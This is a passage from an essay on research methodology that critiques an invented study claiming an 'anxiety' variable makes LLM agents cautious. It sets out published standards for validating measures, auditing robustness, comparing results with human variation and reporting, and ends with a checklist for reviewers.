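| "The module has no effect." | The interval allows a modest effect on the average, and the number may matter in individual runs. |
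| "Anxiety makes people avoid risk." | No people took part. |
| "The simulation shows why anxious people avoid risk." | The model may have learned from its training text that anxious characters play safe. |

A match with research on people would not rescue the last sentence, because an accurate stereotype would produce the same match.

### Results that would justify more

The team would have to repeat the comparison with several independently written prompts, in every model it wants to cover, to make a claim about the word "anxiety" in general. It would have to assign the number at random and show that risky choices fall as the number rises to attribute the effect to the module, preferably both when the number is called "anxiety" and when it has a defined neutral name.

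To support a claim about an anxiety-like process, a study must use a cause that doesn't mention anxiety and measure an outcome that readers wouldn't guess from the word. The gambling study by Ho and colleagues is close to this design because its stories conveyed an emotion without naming it. They tested both anxious and angry stories in preliminary checks but chose anger for the main experiment, partly because the models' ratings of the angry stories were strong and consistent. Their finding that anger had no significant average effect therefore leaves the question about anxiety open.

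The invented team could copy two features of Ho and colleagues' design. The emotional and neutral agents got the same schedules of wins and losses, so luck in the cards couldn't explain a difference between them. Ho and colleagues also presented the game in three ways, as a plain choice, an economic decision and a medical one.

To support a claim about people, the team would need data from people. It could use the simulation to predict an effect, write down the prediction, then give the same gambles to volunteers after a real event that makes some of them anxious. If the volunteers' choices changed by about the predicted amount, that would be one successful prediction. The team would need further evidence to show that the model and the volunteers changed their choices for the same reason.

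### Three published standards

The team could have found most of these problems before choosing its title. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) divides a study into six stages: defining the goal, validating the measure, designing the experiment, running and documenting it, analysing the data, and reporting. Ye and colleagues propose an audit card based on TRAILS, their list of design choices that can change a simulation's result. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits on the claims that simulations of society can support.

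| Standard | Main requirement | Consequence for the anxiety paper | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's workflow | Validate the measure before the experiment, with stronger evidence for stronger claims. | The title can't use "anxiety" or "cautious". | Expert review and a separate validation study |
| Ye and colleagues' audit card | Decide in advance which changes the claim should survive, then test them. | The claim about the module fails when the name changes. | Extra runs, especially for groups of agents |
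| Wu and colleagues' boundaries | Compare averages and variation with human data where the question depends on them. | The paper can't make a claim about people. | Human data, often with several choices per person |

### Naming the measured quantity

Lin warns against the jingle fallacy, which is treating two things as the same because they share a name. He recommends that, by default, researchers name what they measured. They may add "analogous" to a human term if they argue explicitly that what they measured and its human counterpart play similar theoretical roles. They should use the human term alone only after showing that the measure works equivalently in people and models, which Lin says is rarely the case.

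The invented team measured a "risky-choice rate". To call this a measure of "caution", the team would need more than one gamble, because Lin rejects single-item measures of complex constructs. The measure would also have to pass the same tests of stability and prediction as a questionnaire.

Lin's advice is mainly about the name of the outcome, but here the name of the cause is just as misleading. The paper could call the variable a "recent-loss score, shown to the agent as 'anxiety'". Readers would then know both what the code calculates and which word the model read. Renaming the variable only in the paper, without disclosing that word, would hide the input that mattered most.

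A carefully chosen name can still overstate what a test measures. In a worked example, Lin renames "LLM selfhood" as "self-referential response consistency". In one sample item, a user writes "Tell me about quantum entanglement", and the model chooses whether to pick one meaning, mention several, ask the user, or briefly cover them all. This seems to measure how a model handles ambiguous requests more than self-reference. The scores would be evidence about self-reference only if they were related to what the model writes about itself.

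### Deciding which changes should not matter

Ye and colleagues divide claims into three types, according to how much evidence they need:

- Exploratory probes suggest a hypothesis. They need modest checks, but the result shouldn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.
- Mechanism claims explain why an outcome occurs. They need stronger checks of the agents, their memory, the setting and the measurements.
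- Policy and intervention claims concern what would happen if someone changed a rule or a platform. They need the strongest checks, because readers may take them as predictions.

"Anxiety makes AI agents cautious" is a mechanism claim, but the invented study used only one model and one gamble, so it doesn't yet meet the standard for an exploratory probe.

To complete the audit card, a researcher states the claim and lists the changes to test. She marks each change as relevant if it alters the situation under study, or irrelevant if it alters only the way she built the simulation. Before seeing any results, she decides how much they can vary while still supporting the claim. She then reports the size and uncertainty of each change's effect and gives one of four verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

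If the claim is that the module makes agents cautious, the variable's name should be irrelevant. Renaming the variable raises risky choices by 18 points (9 to 27), so if the team decided in advance to tolerate a change of 5 points, the claim is implementation-sensitive. If the claim is instead about the word "anxiety", changing that word is the experiment, and the irrelevant changes would include those to the layout and wording of the rest of the prompt. The team has tested none of these, so the verdict is inconclusive.

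The team could get a much better-sounding verdict, "scope-limited", by calling the name a relevant condition after seeing the results. The conclusion would then be that the module makes agents cautious when its variable is called "anxiety". Ye and colleagues require a justification for each classification, but that leaves room for judgement. In their own simulated social network, they classify the number of posts an agent sees as irrelevant, whereas someone studying social media might consider it essential to the situation. A reviewer should therefore ask when the team made its classifications, as well as what they were.

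### When an average is not enough

Wu and colleagues worry mainly that language models behave like an "average persona" and vary less than people do. They suggest asking whether the research question would still be answerable if every agent behaved like the population average. A study could still answer "Does this word reduce the average rate of risky choices?" but not "Can a few very anxious investors start a panic?", because that depends on how much investors differ.

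The invented study couldn't answer the question about a panic, even with more agents. Each agent makes only one choice, so a rate of 30 per cent could mean either that every agent gambles 30 per cent of the time or that 30 per cent of agents always gamble and the rest never do.

If each agent made ten independent choices, the team could compare how often each one gambled. The standard deviation of these rates would be about 14 percentage points if all the agents had the same tendency to gamble, and about 46 if some always gambled and the rest never did. The team would then need the same measurement from people to know which spread is realistic.

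Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies that were highly cited or came from prominent venues. Fourteen made some comparison with human behaviour. All 14 examined averages, but only nine examined variation, and seven of those found less variation than in people. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how common the problem is, but low variation appeared with many models, personas and settings. When variation is too low, Wu and colleagues want researchers to limit their claims to broad group patterns and not interpret exact proportions or individual agents' decisions.

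They also recommend a "contradiction audit", in which researchers look for studies with conflicting results and try to explain the conflict. The anxiety team would soon find an experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which inducing anxiety made a model explore more in a game with two options. Exploring isn't the same as taking risks, but the result fits poorly with a general claim that anxiety makes agents cautious.

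### Conflicts and costs

In Lin's workflow, a good measure gives similar results when a researcher repeats or rewords it, whereas Wu and colleagues regard agents that behave too similarly as a defect. A researcher can satisfy both by analysing variation between runs of the same agent separately from variation between agents, because if she pools all the runs, she can't tell random fluctuation from diversity. Repeated runs of one agent should give stable average results, and different agents should differ as much as the people they represent.

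Researchers also disagree about how many models a general claim needs. Ye and colleagues ask for several leading models and used four in their own experiments. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as describing only those models, and suggests at least 20 for some statistical methods that estimate differences between models. Lin's position is safer for a claim about language models in general, but many researchers will find it easier to name the models they tested and limit the claim to those.

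The disagreement about policy is harder to resolve. Ye and colleagues would let simulations contribute to policy claims after rigorous audits, and add that claims about human behaviour also need outside validation. Wu and colleagues think simulations should mainly be used to explain patterns and generate hypotheses, and warn that supposed predictions often only reproduce the past. If a bank wanted to use the anxiety study to decide how to warn nervous customers, Wu and colleagues' caution would be more appropriate, because an audit can show that a simulated effect is stable without showing that customers would react the same way.

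A small study can be cheap to run. TRAILS lists 13 kinds of design choice. Testing one alternative for each, with and without the word, at 200 runs per condition, would take 5,200 runs per model. At Larooij and Törnberg's mid-2025 price of about $5 per 100,000 calls, 5,200 runs of one choice each would have cost less than a dollar.

The same audit of a group simulation that needs 100,000 calls per run would have cost about $3,900, even with only 30 runs per condition. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend testing the choices most likely to affect the claim and listing the ones left untested. Expert review and human participants will often cost more than the computing. Lin accepts that his workflow slows research, but considers this better than publishing fragile results.

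### Disclosure and evidence that standards help

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more widely applicable standard, which covers reporting. Its 14 items were developed through two rounds of voting by experts, 80 of whom took part in the second. They include the exact model version, prompts, system instructions, settings and code. The invented team could complete all 14 and still claim that anxiety makes agents cautious, because disclosing these details doesn't show whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

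Feuerriegel and colleagues also accept in their checklist that reporting every prompt word for word may be impractical in agentic systems, so they allow researchers to provide code, configuration files or a structured description instead. But a loose description could leave out a word like "anxiety" that the scaffold adds during the run. Lin's stricter workflow requires researchers to save every prompt exactly as they sent it, which takes only a small text file for a study with 1,000 single choices.

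None of this shows that following a standard leads to better studies. Lin's workflow is a tutorial without original data. Ye and colleagues applied their card to two of their own simulations, but they don't present these applications as preregistered or exhaustive audits. Wu and colleagues review existing practice but don't test the effect of their advice, and the votes on the reporting checklist measure only agreement among experts.

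There is better evidence that individual checks can expose problems. Ye and colleagues' format changes did so, as did the reruns in *The PIMMUR Principles*. To test a whole standard, researchers could give reviewers papers with planted flaws, such as an outcome requested in the prompt. They could randomly assign half the reviewers to use the standard, then measure how many flaws each group finds, how many sound results it wrongly rejects and how long it takes.

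### A checklist for reviewers

Before accepting a psychological claim about AI agents, a reviewer can ask for:

1. **The claim in one sentence.** It should name the models, the task and the target, and use the name of the measured quantity unless the authors have justified a human term.
2. **All the prompts.** The authors should release every prompt as the model received it, including memories, state variables and instructions to graders, together with the code and the raw answers.
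3. **A list of outcomes requested by the scaffold.** It should also include outcomes that the scaffold names or computes.
4. **A result that would count against the claim.** The authors should have written it down before collecting the data. For the anxiety module, it could be "Renaming the variable removes most of the effect."
5. **Runs that separate the word from the mechanism.** These should include the mechanism under a neutral name and the word without the mechanism.
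6. **Tests of harmless changes.** The authors should report the effect for each wording, format and model, and should not count repeated answers as separate participants.
7. **Human data for any claim about people.** The data should cover the effect itself, and the variation between people if the claim depends on it.
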